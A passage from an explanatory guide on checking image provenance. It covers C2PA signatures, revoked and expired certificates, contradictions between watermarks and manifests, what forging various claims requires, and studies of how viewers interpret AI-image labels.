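Months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues checked the AI image with two validators that had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Adobe's Inspect showed the signature as valid, while a tool called Verifieddit showed it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Someone who used only Inspect would have seen a valid camera signature on an AI picture. Using both tools would have revealed that something was wrong, but finding out what would have required searching for news about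 the signer.

C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is for the validator to ask the certificate's issuer about a particular certificate, so the issuer can learn that someone is checking a picture from that signer. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer published lists of revoked certificates, which a validator can download whole and search privately, but C2PA forbids using them.

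A revoked certificate doesn't necessarily discredit every picture signed with it. Jia and colleagues note that the certificate may have been compromised only later, in which case earlier signatures may still be sound. This doesn't apply to the Z6 III, because its signing function was flawed from the day it was released.

### Expired certificates and old trust lists

A genuine tag without a time-stamp fails verification once its certificate expires, so an expired certificate is not evidence against a picture. Some signed files became unverifiable within months. Golaszewski and colleagues compare such failures with US record-keeping rules, which require election records to be kept for 22 months, political advertisements for two years and some financial records for 25 months.

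Checkers can save the validator's full, dated report when they first examine a file. If the tag later fails, they can show that it once passed.

Validators may also disagree because they use different lists of recognized authorities. C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026 and now has an official one. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, validators may consult both during the transition but must distinguish between them, and the Verify website used the interim list. C2PA warns that tools may flag older credentials as relying on outdated authorities. A warning about the signer is therefore worth checking with a second validator, noting which list each one uses.

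### When the watermark contradicts the tag

A valid tag can also omit the fact that AI made the image. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL, added an invisible watermark to each and signed copies with two different manifests. One manifest recorded that an AI model had created the picture, and the other recorded only an edit in a photo editor. Both manifests were valid, because a signature protects whatever the signer wrote, and C2PA doesn't require signing software to check the pixels for an existing watermark.

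The Verify website showed the same picture as AI-generated with one manifest and as human-edited with the other. Its only warning was about the researchers' homemade certificate, and they expect that a certificate from a recognized authority would remove the warning.

Nemecek and colleagues propose reading the two signals together:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | No evidence either way | Evidence of AI, but no history |
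| Valid manifest | The manifest is the only evidence | The two agree if the manifest declares AI, and conflict if it doesn't |

This check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly. In 2,000 of them the manifest contradicted the watermark, and the researchers had compressed, cropped or degraded 1,500 of those before signing. The conditions were easy, though, because the researchers knew which watermark to look for, chose a very robust one and included no real photographs.

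A checker who finds such a conflict should not assume fraud. A designer may have downloaded an AI picture from a site that had already stripped its tag, then retouched it and exported it with new credentials, leaving the editing software no AI label to carry forward. The watermark detector may have raised a false alarm, as TrustMark's detector does on some unmarked images. Someone may also have copied a watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it. Jia and colleagues advise recording the conflict as a finding in its own right. The checker should then ask the signer for the file they started from.

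### What a forger needs

Forging EXIF data needs no key, camera or certificate, and neither does adding a false AI label without a signature. A false statement that carries a signature takes more effort:

| False statement | What the forger needs | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A false EXIF date, camera or location | A free metadata editor | Contradictions in the file or the scene |
| An unsigned AI label on a real photograph | A free metadata editor | The original file |
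| A camera's signature on an AI image | A certified camera with a flaw, or a stolen key | Revocation, if the validator checks for it |
| A signed history that leaves out the use of AI | Signing software with a recognized certificate | A watermark, if one is still readable |

Signatures make forgery harder, and an issuer can withdraw its certificates after a forgery, as Nikon did, which is not possible with a false EXIF date. But a signed forgery does more damage, because a checker who would doubt an EXIF field may trust a validator's result without looking further. Some data inside a signed file is as easy to change as EXIF, including the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph.

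### How viewers read labels

Most people never open a validator. They see only whether a post has a short label, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how they interpret a label or its absence.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in the US and the EU in April 2025. Each person saw 24 social media posts and said whether they believed the claim in each. The posts were split equally between true and false claims, and half of each had AI images and half had human-made ones. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some wrong or missing labels.

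Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for, which were false claims with AI images. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But those who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group without labels, scoring 0.41 against 0.47 on a scale where zero means guessing.

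About half of the people who saw labels saw only correct ones. For them, a missing label meant that the image was human-made. They mistakenly treated this as support for the caption, although a genuine photograph can illustrate a false story. They were also suspicious of the labels, and 67.3% of them reported noticing AI images without a label when there were none.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, six with AI images and six with real news photographs. Two groups saw labels on three of the AI images, reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. Both labels lowered the rating by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 standard deviations), with no measurable difference between the two wordings. Seeing labels raised the rating of unlabelled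 pictures by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

Some of that rise was reasonable, because only three of the nine unlabelled pictures were AI-made, compared with half of all the pictures in the experiment. The rise was also clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled AI images, though the study was too small to confirm the difference. A missing label deserves less trust on a real platform than in the experiment, since even the best performers in the March 2026 audit missed a third of AI posts.

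Larger experiments agree only in part. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two surveys in which a total of 11,044 participants rated political news posts. Labels made people less willing to believe and share a post even when its claim was true, and labelling only some AI images made the others seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments in which labels changed what people thought about how a political image was made but not whether they considered it truthful. Labels had almost no net effect on how people judged later unlabelled AI images, because some people took a missing label as a sign of authenticity, but seeing labels also made people more sceptical in general.

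People can distrust real photographs even when nobody labels them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many participants thought the real photograph was AI-made. People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was genuine, and they thought less of the outlet. Labels reduced these effects slightly but did little to correct mistaken beliefs about which pictures were real.

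Moderators should publish their findings about the image and the claim separately. Labels such as "AI-generated image, accurate report" and "real photograph, false caption" describe common posts that a single AI label doesn't cover. Jia and colleagues also want "credentials unavailable" kept distinct from "AI-generated" and "edited after capture". A missing tag alone doesn't justify labeling a picture "authentic".
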